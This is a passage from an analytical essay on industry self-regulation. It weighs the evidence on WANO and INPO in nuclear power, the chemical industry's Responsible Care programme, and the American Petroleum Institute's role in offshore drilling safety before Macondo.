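The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) has spread INPO's way of inspecting plants around the world, but its teams have no common regulator or insurer behind them, as INPO's do in the United States. In the United States, start-ups are designing reactors that they might run without joining INPO. These cases give some idea of what the inspections can achieve by themselves, though neither is a clean test. WANO also has to cope with many languages and reactor designs, and the start-ups have hardly any operating record.

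### A club with every operator in it

The Chernobyl accident of 1986 affected the world's nuclear operators roughly as Three Mile Island had affected the American ones. They realised, as WANO's managing director Felgate (2012) put it in *Post-Fukushima WANO*, that an event at one plant would affect every plant, and they founded WANO in May 1989. By 2012 it had 120 members, including every company that ran a commercial nuclear plant, and regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Its head office is in London.

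INPO runs the Atlanta centre. The other centres' peer reviews work much like an INPO evaluation. A team of experts from other members' plants visits and reports on what the plant does well and what it should improve. INPO and WANO now judge plants by common criteria covering 15 areas, according to INPO's account in the NRC's national report.

WANO keeps its reviews confidential, as INPO does, but WANO's confidentiality probably harms the public more. In the United States, a property insurer reads INPO's evaluation reports and the NRC hears about the worst problems, but no such arrangement covers WANO's whole membership. *Lessons learned WANO action to improve Nuclear Safety* (Stricker, 2012), by WANO's chairman, lists the policy on transparency and confidentiality alongside the risk of losing the public's trust.

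WANO also has little leverage over a member that ignores a report. Its members answer to separate national regulators, some much stricter than others, and no single insurer covers them all and bases premiums on WANO's findings. Expulsion would be an awkward threat, because an expelled company could keep running its reactors under its national licence, and WANO would lose access to the plants it most needed to review. Stricker called WANO a voluntary organisation whose members nevertheless have obligations. Members must host reviews, report accurate data, lend staff and accept criticism from other members' chief executives.

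Some members took these obligations lightly. Felgate (2011) reported in *Post-Fukushima WANO*, an earlier talk with the same title, that WANO had by then reviewed every station in the world at least once, but 21 stations had missed its goal of a review every six years. Some had gone 10 to 13 years between reviews. WANO also wanted at least one event report a year from each reactor, but received none from about 30. At the time, INPO was visiting every American site about every two years. Distance and money must explain some of the difference, but an American utility that turned INPO's inspectors away would also have put its insurance at risk.

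Felgate's safety indicators had improved over 20 years but had levelled off in the last five, and the gap between the best and worst quarters of plants hadn't closed. The persistent gap is disappointing because peer pressure ought to help the weakest plants most. He also said that 62 percent of the most important events of 2010 were directly related to experience the industry already had.

### What the reviewers saw at Tokyo Electric

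On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at Fukushima Daiichi, a Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) plant on Japan's Pacific coast. Without cooling, three reactor cores melted.

Outside bodies had reviewed TEPCO repeatedly before the accident. Its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) lists six WANO reviews, not counting follow-up visits: two at Fukushima Daiichi, one at the nearby Fukushima Daini plant, two at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and one at head office. A Japanese industry body had carried out four more reviews, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had carried out two.

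The reviewers mostly found things to improve in operations, maintenance and radiation control. TEPCO acted on each finding, but the lessons tended to stay within the department concerned. A review or audit was always under way, and employees felt that the follow-up inspections disrupted their normal work. They seemed to concentrate on avoiding findings, and when they got one, they dealt with it neatly. INPO tries to discourage this by giving plants credit for finding their own faults.

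These findings had little to do with the tsunami. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American think tank, concluded that the plant would have survived if its owner, TEPCO, had upgraded the design earlier to match best safety practice. TEPCO and the Japanese regulator, NISA, had paid too little attention to evidence that large tsunamis flooded the region about once every thousand years. In 2008, preliminary simulations suggested that TEPCO had seriously underestimated the danger. The company didn't follow them up and reported them to NISA only on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

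TEPCO blames this kind of silence partly on its employees' fear that if they announced a newly discovered risk, regulators and local communities would demand excessive countermeasures and perhaps a long shutdown. They had some reason to fear this, because after the company disclosed in 2002 that it had covered up problems in its inspection records, its president and five executives resigned, and by April 2003 all its reactors were out of service for new checks. Those penalties were for concealment, but employees may have mainly remembered how much the company suffered when bad news came out.

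A company should be able to raise such a worry safely with a confidential industry body. But WANO's reviewers were there to examine how people ran the plant, not whether its design could withstand flooding from the sea, so TEPCO had no obvious occasion to tell them about it.

For this reason, Fukushima is a poor test of insurer leverage and closed membership. If WANO had had a powerful insurer and a credible threat of expulsion, TEPCO might have taken its radiation-control findings more seriously, but the plant would still have flooded. INPO had both and still missed the hole at Davis-Besse. The regulatory floor is the condition that clearly failed in Japan, since the Carnegie Endowment found that NISA hadn't reviewed TEPCO's simulations.

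The accident reflects worse on WANO's sharing of experience than on its reviews. In 1991 seawater leaked from a corroded pipe into the emergency generator room at Fukushima Daiichi and stopped a diesel generator. TEPCO now admits that this resembled the 2011 disaster. Floodwater hit the Blayais plant in France in 1999, and a tsunami hit the Madras plant in India in 2004. Felgate listed both when asking whether the industry should have been better prepared. WANO didn't need expertise in reactor design to ask other coastal plants whether the same thing could happen to them.

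### What WANO changed

WANO's board set up a commission on 30 March 2011. All 14 members were senior industry figures, so WANO was in effect judging itself. World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO* reported the organisation's position that the accident "was not a failure of WANO" but had exposed gaps in its work on emergency preparedness, severe accident management, on-site fuel storage and, to some extent, design. Stricker had been blunter in April. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011), he said that the industry had been overconfident and that WANO hadn't yet applied the lessons of past disasters to reactor design.

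The denial is fair if WANO is judged by the job its members had given it, but they had left much of what mattered at Fukushima out of that job.

In October 2011 the members unanimously approved the commission's recommendations.

| | Before the accident | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Review of each station | Goal of every six years | Every four years |
| Follow-up visit | Between reviews in most regions | Two years after the review |
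| Subjects | Mainly the prevention of accidents | Also emergency preparedness, severe accidents, fuel storage and some aspects of design |
| Review of company management | Some members, including TEPCO | Every member within six years |

WANO also decided to add an assessment or grade to its reviews. Kearney (2011) reports in *WANO expands scope of activities* that the reforms included sanctions for members that don't comply. Sanctions directly address the problem of the 21 late stations, but their strength is limited by members' willingness to use them on one another.

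WANO later announced that it had delivered its post-Fukushima projects, which were meant for more than 460 plants. This means the new procedures exist, but it doesn't show that plants became safer. The change in scope was also narrower than it sounds. WANO said it had to be "very thoughtful and selective" about which parts of a design to evaluate, NS Energy reported. By 2018 its reviewers were checking whether a plant properly managed the design features it needed for safety, but they didn't evaluate the design itself or recommend changes to it, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). Such a team could tell a company to look after its flood defences better, but it apparently wouldn't say that the defences were too low, which is still the national regulator's job.

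Some evidence on candour from the same period points both ways. On 17 March 2011, six days after the tsunami, WANO asked all its members to check whether their plants could cope with floods, a total loss of power and other events beyond what they were designed for. It got answers for every commercial reactor except those at the two Fukushima plants. The members admitted to many gaps, including 218 involving equipment that they would need in an earthquake but that wasn't built to withstand one. They did this without an insurer or a common regulator to compel them, although the recent disaster probably gave them a stronger motive than WANO can usually count on.

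In February 2012, the Kori 1 reactor in South Korea lost all AC power for 12 minutes while shut down for refuelling. One emergency generator failed to start and the other was out for maintenance. The station manager hid the event from the regulator and from the head office of the plant's operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, which had an executive on WANO's post-Fukushima commission. Commitment from a company's leaders doesn't guarantee candour at its plants, and WANO can't circulate lessons from events that plants hide from head office.

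### The start-ups and INPO

INPO faces a different problem in the United States. All current operators there belong to it, but dozens of new companies want to build reactors, and most have never built one.

The Department of Energy's pilot programme for such companies aimed to get new reactors sustaining a nuclear reaction by 4 July 2026. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies taking part, Natura Resources, was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

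INPO's members own or operate plants, host its evaluations and can face suspension. Companies in its supplier programme design and sell reactors and equipment, and they take part in INPO's activities voluntarily. A start-up that hasn't joined the supplier programme hasn't refused an inspection, because it has no commercial plant to inspect. But many of the new developers want to own their plants instead of selling them to utilities, and those companies will eventually have to decide whether to become members.

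None of the nine told Camacho that it would stay out. Oklo hoped to join the supplier programme as early as 2026. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said joining was possible but made no commitment. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy didn't say whether they would join, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics didn't reply. The number of pilot companies in the programme may well have risen since April, and Oklo alone would double it. The pilot companies also seem less interested than other developers. INPO had 11 reactor vendors in the programme, nondisclosure agreements with seven more companies and early contacts with another five.

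Aalo was waiting to learn how the NRC would oversee very small reactors before committing to INPO's framework. An adviser to the company also said adapting INPO's model to smaller reactors needed careful thought. INPO's executive Jeff Place accepts that the organisation developed around large conventional plants. Many of the new reactor companies still have only designs on paper, so they have little immediate use for advice on running a reactor. Unlike the utilities that founded INPO, they also have trade secrets to protect from one another.

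Cost may also matter, although the evidence comes from an outsider. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that these businesses will question anything that doesn't directly add to their profits. Newcomers haven't seen INPO make a plant more efficient, so they are more likely to regard it as red tape.

Place responds that good practice saves money. He puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million. Camacho also cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects, rather than comparing real plants, and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Place told Gallier that, although designs differ, people can make errors at any plant, and pumps, turbines and other equipment outside the reactor are often similar. INPO also has some experience with unusual designs, having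 helped start up a gas-cooled plant at Shidao Bay in China. It has set up an advisory committee through which newcomers can ask for changes in how it works.

The financial argument is probably weaker for the smallest reactors. A shutdown is expensive for a large plant partly because the plant stops selling a lot of electricity, and a microreactor has much less to sell.

Place also argues that a serious event at any nuclear plant, including a newcomer's, would hurt the whole industry. This is true, but it mainly gives the existing utilities a reason to want the start-ups in INPO. A company with one small reactor can lose only what its investors have put in, while a utility with ten reactors could lose far more from the same accident, so the start-up may be tempted to free ride. But a start-up that hopes to sell hundreds of reactors needs the public to trust the first few, so the more ambitious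 start-ups may see the value of INPO without being pushed.

### Fewer government inspections

At the White House's direction, the NRC is shifting resources from oversight to licensing just as these companies arrive. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified many of the changes, including a plan for fewer power plant inspections, by citing the industry's strong safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does."

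The industry had asked for changes of this kind. *Accelerating NRC Reform* (July 2025), a set of proposals from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, called on the NRC to eliminate or streamline some of its routine inspections. It also proposed that advanced reactors with demonstrably lower risks have fewer resident inspectors (NRC staff stationed at plants) or none. The NRC doesn't have to grant all of these requests.

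Nieh's argument has some force for plants that INPO evaluates. But INPO is also trying to move more of its strong plants into its lightest category of monitoring, and the good results that justify both reductions come from decades when INPO and the NRC both watched plants more closely. INPO also seems to have needed the NRC's power to keep a plant closed at Peach Bottom.

The argument fails for a company outside INPO. The NRC would inspect it less because of a safety culture that other companies built, and INPO wouldn't make up for the missing inspections.

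There is a reasonable case for inspecting some new plants less, because a very small reactor contains less radioactive material than a large one and more inspection isn't always better. TEPCO complained that its regulator's four safety inspections a year concentrated on quality-management paperwork, so its staff produced manuals and evidence instead of thinking about larger dangers. But these are reasons to match inspections to a plant's own risks and record, and a new company doesn't have a record yet.

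The NRC could deal with much of the problem by offering lighter inspection only to plants that accept INPO's evaluations or something equally demanding. It already does something similar with training. Its training rule, which the industry usually meets through INPO's accreditation, will apply to any newcomer that licenses a reactor under either of the NRC's two main sets of rules. The rule gives many newcomers a reason to deal with INPO, which is talking to newcomers about adapting its accreditation process. But a company could get its training accredited without letting INPO inspect the rest of its plant.

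### Could insurers make them join?

Insurers could still push the start-ups towards INPO. Camacho reports that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. NEIL, the utilities' mutual insurer, goes further and expects the companies it insures to be active INPO members or show equivalent oversight. So a start-up with an NRC licence and a NEIL policy would be in almost the same position as a utility today.

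But a start-up may not need NEIL as much as a utility does. A small reactor should cost less to replace and clean up, so its owner might persuade the NRC to accept less property insurance than it normally requires, or find the money elsewhere. Established utilities also own NEIL, and some of them could compete with the start-ups. If NEIL insisted on an expensive form of membership designed for large plants, a start-up could plausibly complain that its rivals were using safety to keep it out. NEIL's willingness to accept equivalent oversight would help to answer that complaint, provided a small company can meet the standard.

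Customers may sometimes have more influence than insurers. If a utility buys and runs a start-up's reactor, the plant comes under INPO through the utility's membership.

Neither route does much for the first reactors in the pilot programme. They run with the Department of Energy's authorisation instead of an NRC licence, so the NRC's insurance rule doesn't apply to them. Place told Gallier in January 2026 that INPO's role there was still unclear, and that INPO would talk to the owners again when the reactors went commercial. That could be late, because some accidents have happened soon after a reactor entered service. Of the six that Stricker listed in a 2012 talk, one came within days, Three Mile Island after three months, another after four months and Chernobyl after two years. A list of accidents can't show how risky new reactors are on average, and Fukushima Daiichi was decades old, but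 the early accidents are a reason to want experienced outsiders at a plant before it starts up.

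## Chemicals: Responsible Care

In December 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate gas and killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical producers responded the next year with Responsible Care, a programme whose members promise to do more about safety and pollution than the law requires. The main American trade association, then the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in October 1989. The UK Chemical Industries Association adopted it the same year and later made it compulsory for its members. By the tenth anniversary, critics were calling for stricter regulation instead, according to Process Engineering's *Responsible Care racks up ten years of action* (2000).

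Besides Bhopal, the American association was worried about public opinion. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and the unfavourable share rose from 40 to 58 percent. The industry's own polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so a company that cleaned up alone could expect little credit for it.

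The American programme is a good test of whether shared norms are enough, because it had a code, meetings and shared know-how but almost no penalties for more than ten years. Most chemical companies never joined, so researchers can compare members with non-members, which they cannot do for American nuclear plants.

### A code without inspectors

The association gave its members ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with the local community, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health, distribution, and the safe use of products by customers.

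King and Lenox point out that the codes specified what companies should do but not what they should achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. A company could comply by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the report. The association told members to move "at the pace that's right for them" as long as they reported continued progress. Its stated policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. It had recently begun to contact slow members and offer them help. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

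The association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, but membership was voluntary. Its roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output. Of the roughly 1,500 chemical firms in King and Lenox's data, only 130 took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996, although these were large companies that owned about a third of the plants. Nash notes that firms could get many of the benefits of a trade association, such as its lobbying, without joining.

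The association put considerable informal pressure on its members. It held thousands of meetings a year where they could discuss problems, and it believed that embarrassing a laggard in front of other companies was its most effective tool. It also ran workshops on good environmental practice. If Gunningham and Rees are right about industrial morality, it should have worked in this industry.

### Who joined, and how fast they improved

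King and Lenox tested the programme using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which American manufacturers have had to report their releases of listed chemicals since 1987. They used reports from 3,606 chemical plants for 1987 to 1996, including the three years before the programme took effect.

A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. Each chemical's weight was based on the smallest spill that companies had to report to the government as an emergency. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

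Large plants also emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. For each line of business in each year, King and Lenox estimated the emissions to expect from a plant with a given number of employees:

expected emissions = a + b × size + c × size²

A plant's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions, in standardised units, so a positive score meant the plant was dirtier than similar plants. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants given more weight.

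Members polluted more than similar non-members and worked in more polluting parts of the industry. They were also larger, concentrated more on chemicals and had better-known names. King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students in New York which companies they had heard of. Well-known firms had the most reputation to lose, and heavy polluters stood to benefit most from advice or from looking respectable.

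This fits the prediction of adverse selection, though not perfectly. Most of the members in 1990 already belonged to the association when it adopted the programme, so Responsible Care can't have attracted them. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence. They were also dirtier than the firms that stayed out, but so were the companies that left. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations.

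Adverse selection may not be inevitable either. In 2003 Lenox and Nash compared Responsible Care with three other trade association programmes. Their comparison suggested that a programme can avoid attracting the worst firms if its association is willing to expel members that don't comply.

Once in the program, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members from 1990 to 1996. King and Lenox found a gap of 0.045 a year when comparing firms and 0.021 when comparing individual plants. Both gaps were statistically significant but not huge. The larger was about a ninth of the standard deviation of yearly changes in firms' scores, which was about 0.4.

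The result weakened when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms that their data didn't capture. This method in effect compares each firm with itself over time, so the estimate of the programme's effect depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members still seemed to do worse, but the difference could have been due to chance. King and Lenox warned against saying confidently that Responsible Care had slowed members' improvement, though they were more confident that it hadn't sped it up.

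King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have accidentally helped the public by drawing the attention of activists and others to firms that hadn't joined.

Members might instead have already made the cheap improvements before 1990. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that they were dirtier than their peers that year, unless they only looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox raise this possibility themselves, and if it is right, this method would have made members look worse for reporting candidly.

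The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Firms outside the association improved at least as fast as its members, so the decline alone doesn't show that the association reduced emissions. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that Lenox attributed the decline mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

### Did the programme cause the difference?

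Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so even a careful comparison of members with non-members may partly reflect which companies joined. If the firms that joined were the ones that found it hardest to cut pollution, they would have improved slowly anyway, and the scheme would look less effective than it was. It would look more effective than it was if companies that already planned to clean up were more likely to join.

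In the working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, the economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve this problem. They also doubted some of King and Lenox's data. King and Lenox had estimated plant sizes in earlier years partly from the yearly changes in production that plants reported to the government, and plants reported these inconsistently. A plant whose output fell by 20 percent might write 0.8, 8 or 80.

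Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's solution relied on the fact that a company joins as a whole, while pollution differs from plant to plant. Suppose Dow Chemical faces strong pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. It will have to do much of what Responsible Care requires there anyway, so joining adds less work. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons that have little to do with Louisiana. From many such cases, they could estimate how membership affects a plant that didn't prompt the decision to join. For companies with only one plant, they used other influences on joining, such as whether the company belonged to the association before the programme began.

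The working paper and its 2013 published version reach different estimates. Both cover 1988 to 2001 and weight pollution by toxicity.

| | Working paper | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 2,735 | 3,278 |
| Firms | 1,523 | 1,759 |
| Estimated effect of membership | No clear effect on air pollution per employee (95% confidence interval from a 2% fall to a 12% rise) | Pollution 15.9% higher; pollution intensity 15.1% higher |
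| Average yearly fall among all plants | 6% | 4% |

If the published estimate of a 15.9 percent increase in pollution is right, belonging to Responsible Care set a plant back about four years of normal progress. The working paper found an increase, of 7 to 9 percent, only in some versions of the analysis. Such a large change between drafts is a reason not to rely on the exact published figure. But neither draft found that the programme reduced pollution on average, and even the most favourable end of the working paper's range is a reduction of only 2 percent.

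Another weakness of the method is that what happens in New Jersey may directly affect Louisiana. Dow's engineers might learn something in New Jersey that helps them clean up both plants, which would make Responsible Care look better than it was. Or the company might move its dirtiest production to Louisiana, making the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's statistical checks found no problem with their assumptions, though they acknowledge that no test can prove such assumptions true.

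The working paper supports King and Lenox's account of which companies joined. The programme appeared to do several times as much damage when Gamper-Rabindran and Finger didn't correct for companies' choice to join as when they did. Much of the bad record therefore seems to come from companies that would have had poor records with or without Responsible Care.

The effect of membership also varied among plants. It looked worst at plants that had been fairly clean, while the dirtiest plants may have improved a little, perhaps because other companies pressed them or showed them what to do. This supports the idea that peers influence the worst performers, but only weakly, because the working paper found a statistically clear reduction at only about 1 percent of participating plants. An earlier study of 16 facilities, which King and Lenox describe, had found that Responsible Care had most influence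 on companies that already had an environmental programme.

Researchers still disagree about whether voluntary pollution programmes work. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list some studies that found them quite effective and others that found them useless or harmful. But the pollution evidence on Responsible Care before 2002 fairly consistently shows no benefit.

### Accidents may have fallen

The same two economists reached a much more favourable result when they studied accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) used data on 2,963 plants and 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership made accidents less likely.

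The slides titled *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* define the relevant accidents as those that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They give the yearly cost of accidents in the American chemical industry as $3 billion to $5 billion.

A programme could prevent accidents while doing nothing about pollution, because companies have a stronger financial incentive to prevent accidents than to cut legal pollution. An explosion can wreck a company's equipment, injure its workers and halt its sales for months. A company that keeps within its permits can release chemicals every day and pay very little for it, while a cleaner process costs money. In the invented example of the twenty firms, a company gets back 4 of the 10 it spends on preventing accidents, but it might get back almost nothing of what it spends on reducing legal pollution.

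This matters most when a programme works mainly by sharing knowledge. If a workshop teaches a company a cheaper way to prevent runaway reactions, the company will probably use it, because its money now buys more safety. Many accidents also involve procedures and training, which managers can change fairly quickly. King and Lenox observe that big cuts in pollution, by contrast, often come all at once, when a plant installs a new process or a device such as a scrubber, which removes chemicals from its exhaust. Advice from other companies doesn't cover the cost of that equipment.

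Other companies also have more reason to care about a member's accidents than about its everyday emissions. Bhopal damaged the whole industry's reputation, which one plant's permitted emissions would not do. Peer pressure is likely to be strongest where the shared reputation is most at risk, so members may have pressed one another on process safety and neglected the pollution code.

Safety measures can occasionally raise emissions. For example, a plant may vent gas to stop a tank from bursting. This probably explains little of the difference.

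Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's accident result depends on the assumption that regulatory pressure over pollution affects whether a company joins Responsible Care but doesn't directly affect its accidents. That may not be quite true. A company that replaces old equipment to meet a pollution rule may also get rid of valves and pipes that were about to fail, so some of the apparent benefit of membership could have come from the law. The direction of the result is still plausible, and the result is the best evidence that Responsible Care improved anything measurable at its members' plants in the program's early years.

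Barnett and King studied a different benefit, protection from the harm that one company's accident does to others. They found that this harm increased after a major crisis in the industry and decreased once the industry had formed Responsible Care. This suggests the programme worked for companies that joined to protect their reputations.

Other companies may have suffered less because outsiders had good reason to trust them more, which would fit the accident study. The programme may also have improved the industry's image faster than it improved the plants. King and Lenox compare the association with a fishermen's union, which can't protect its members' income without protecting the fish. But a trade association can help its members by changing what people think of them, whether or not they pollute less.

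Reduced spillovers could also weaken the programme over time. If a chemical company no longer expects a competitor's accident to hurt it much, it has less reason to help make that competitor safer.

### Bringing in outside auditors

The association overhauled Responsible Care in the early 2000s. By 2002, the industry was telling critics that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify, the Duke Chronicle reported. From 2005, every participating company had to get independent certification.

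This addressed a weakness that researchers had repeatedly identified. King and Lenox had called for "informed outsiders" to police such programmes. Outsiders have less reason to protect a member or to harm a business rival with a bad verdict, but they need enough access to know what happens in a plant. According to Andrew King's Tuck School of Business article, a federal report said his research with Lenox had directly helped improve the programme.

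Certification doesn't seem to have reduced accidents much, if at all. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 facilities belonging to members and non-members from 1996 to 2010. They measured how accidents changed at members' facilities after certification became compulsory, and subtracted the change at non-members' facilities over the same years. This removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new federal rule or a recession. The average effect of certification was statistically insignificant.

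Certification may still have had some effect. Serious accidents are rare, so even a study of more than a thousand facilities could miss a modest improvement. If membership had already made plants safer in the 1990s, as the earlier accident study suggests, auditors also had less room to improve safety further. And certification might have reduced pollution more than accidents. King's article reports that members later became more likely to have the kind of management system that reduces toxic waste, although he had a stake in the reforms' success.

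There is still good reason to doubt that certification fixes Responsible Care. An auditor who certifies a management system checks that the company has procedures and follows them. Staff can learn to satisfy audits without looking for larger dangers, as happened at TEPCO. Auditors who know the process less well than INPO's visiting peers, or spend less time at the plant, would probably miss problems that INPO's teams would notice.

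Certification shows whether a company follows the code, but does not necessarily penalize one that ignores it. An auditor can refuse to certify a company, but only the association can expel it. Certification can therefore deal with companies that sign the code and then ignore it if the association acts when one fails its audit. A company can also avoid the audit altogether by leaving the association.

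### Promises to the government

If outside auditors aren't enough to make self-regulation work, government inspectors might be. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to self-regulation, to find out when those commitments led to better compliance.

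Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Watching the competitors may matter because managers who spend money on compliance want to know that their competitors can't save money by cheating. This supports a regulatory floor more strongly than the nuclear case can, since all American nuclear plants had the same regulator.

But Short and Toffel also found that facilities were more likely to follow through if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. One explanation is that a threat weakens managers' own willingness to do the right thing, so they promise whatever will make the regulator go away and lose interest when it does. Another possibility is that regulators tended to threaten facilities that were already in trouble and would have broken their promises anyway.

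The two results can be reconciled. A company that is inspected frequently knows that somebody will notice if its standards slip, but it hasn't been accused of anything. This resembles the approach that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend for regulators. The study is less encouraging for a government that wants to order an industry to regulate itself or face punishment, because companies might make many promises they don't intend to keep.

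Facilities with a poor record of compliance were also significantly less likely to do what they had promised. These facilities most need to improve, so Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. But the facilities they studied had made promises about obeying the law, while much of Responsible Care asked for more than the law did. Close inspection might make a company meet its legal limits without making it go further.

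### The law, the insurers and the exits

The American chemical industry had to meet minimum legal requirements throughout. The Clean Air Act required plants that emitted significant amounts of hazardous air pollutants to match the technology of the cleanest plants making the same kind of product. Federal workplace rules covered serious accidents, and the reporting law that created the Toxic Release Inventory let neighbours, journalists and economists check what companies said about themselves.

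These laws applied to members and non-members alike, so the pollution studies measure the effect of Responsible Care beyond that of the laws. On average, the program seems not to have reduced pollution any further, and it may have increased it. Baseline regulation was therefore not enough to make this body effective. Firms outside the association improved under the law and public pressure alone.

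Responsible Care also had little connection to the law. The chemical association had only its members' unverified self-assessments, so it had much less to tell a regulator than INPO did. A company that ignored the pollution code but stayed within its permits had done nothing the government could punish. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" behind INPO. The chemical industry also had a regulator, but that regulator didn't back up Responsible Care.

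No insurer backed the programme either, and the chemical industry had no equivalent of NEIL, the nuclear utilities' mutual insurer. The programme may even have reduced the pressure on companies to be careful. King and Lenox describe the "smoke screen" of membership as a kind of informal insurance, and a careless company could get it as easily as a careful one.

At least before 2005, insurers would have struggled to use the programme even if they had been interested, because a self-assessment that everyone signs and nobody checks is almost useless for setting a premium. With reliable inspections, an insurer might have done a lot to reduce accidents, since it would have to pay for some of them. It would have had much less reason to reduce pollution within legal limits, which rarely leads to a claim. So an insurer would probably have strengthened accident prevention, the part of Responsible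 Care that already seems to have worked best.

Closed membership was the condition most clearly missing. More than 1,300 of the firms in King and Lenox's data made and sold chemicals without belonging to the association. An expelled company would have lost some help, some influence over the association's lobbying and a little public credit, but it would have kept its plants, its permits and probably most of its customers. As in the example of the twenty firms, such a mild penalty was unlikely to change anyone's behaviour, and the chemical companies could see that there was almost no chance of being expelled.

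Antitrust law made this hard to fix, but the association had one possible way around the problem. In its codes on distribution and the safe use of products, it asked members to audit the environmental performance of suppliers and customers, and to train them where necessary. Its members made most of the industry's output, so many smaller firms must have bought from or sold to them. If each large member had independently decided to deal only with companies that passed a serious audit, staying outside Responsible Care would have become much more expensive.

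## Offshore oil: the American Petroleum Institute and the Center for Offshore Safety

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, and the gas exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven people died, and the well leaked into the sea for almost three months. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association and principal lobbyist, had written many of the technical standards that the government adopted as binding rules for offshore operations. The chemical companies in Responsible Care at least answered to laws that their association hadn't written.

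Regulators had good reasons to use API's standards. API's committees included engineers who knew how to drill wells, the government couldn't match those engineers' salaries, and many other countries relied on the same standards. But using them let the industry help set the minimum requirements it had to meet.

### Lobbying against a safety rule

In 1991 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), then the federal offshore regulator, announced that it was considering requiring each company to run a safety management system, a set of routines for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls worked. At the time, MMS inspectors mostly checked equipment against detailed requirements. Three years earlier, a fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea had killed 167 people. Britain responded by requiring companies to show, in a "safety case", how they would control the major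 hazards of each installation.

API asked MMS to wait while it developed a voluntary standard, according to the campaign group Oil Change International's *API is compromised says deepwater report*. MMS agreed, and API published the standard in 1993. The National Academies' 2016 study *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* reports that, from 1996, MMS asked companies to submit their safety figures voluntarily. Seventy did so for 1998 but only 17 for 2009, and the responding companies' share of offshore production fell from 85 to 47 percent. For 2010, the year of the spill, the number of companies rose to 91. A company could have run a good safety system without answering the survey, but the pattern fits Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, which predicts that voluntary effort declines when the threat of regulation does.

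In 2006 MMS asked whether it should make safety management compulsory. API and another industry group, the Offshore Operators Committee, wanted to keep it voluntary. Regulators from Norway, Australia and the Netherlands urged MMS to require the full system. MMS also suggested a trial in which companies with outstanding records would run the full system in return for fewer inspections and approvals, but only one company showed interest.

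MMS proposed a limited compulsory rule in 2009. The two industry groups replied that they couldn't see how the rule would have prevented losses of well control, which made up 14 of the 33 accidents MMS used to justify it. The National Academies committee concluded that most of those 14 had come from absent or failed management systems. The groups sent their reply 25 days after the Montara well blew out off Australia, while the well was still leaking. Macondo blew out seven months later, with similar root causes.

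API's work on cement is harder to interpret. Cement fills the gap between a well's steel pipe and the surrounding rock, and keeps oil and gas from rising through it. Cementing was the most common problem when companies lost control of wells, so in 2000 MMS asked API for a standard on it. After repeated delays, API issued the standard in May 2010, a month after the explosion. According to the committee, the standard dealt effectively with the faults behind Montara and Macondo. API evidently had the expertise to write a good standard, but nobody had made it finish sooner.

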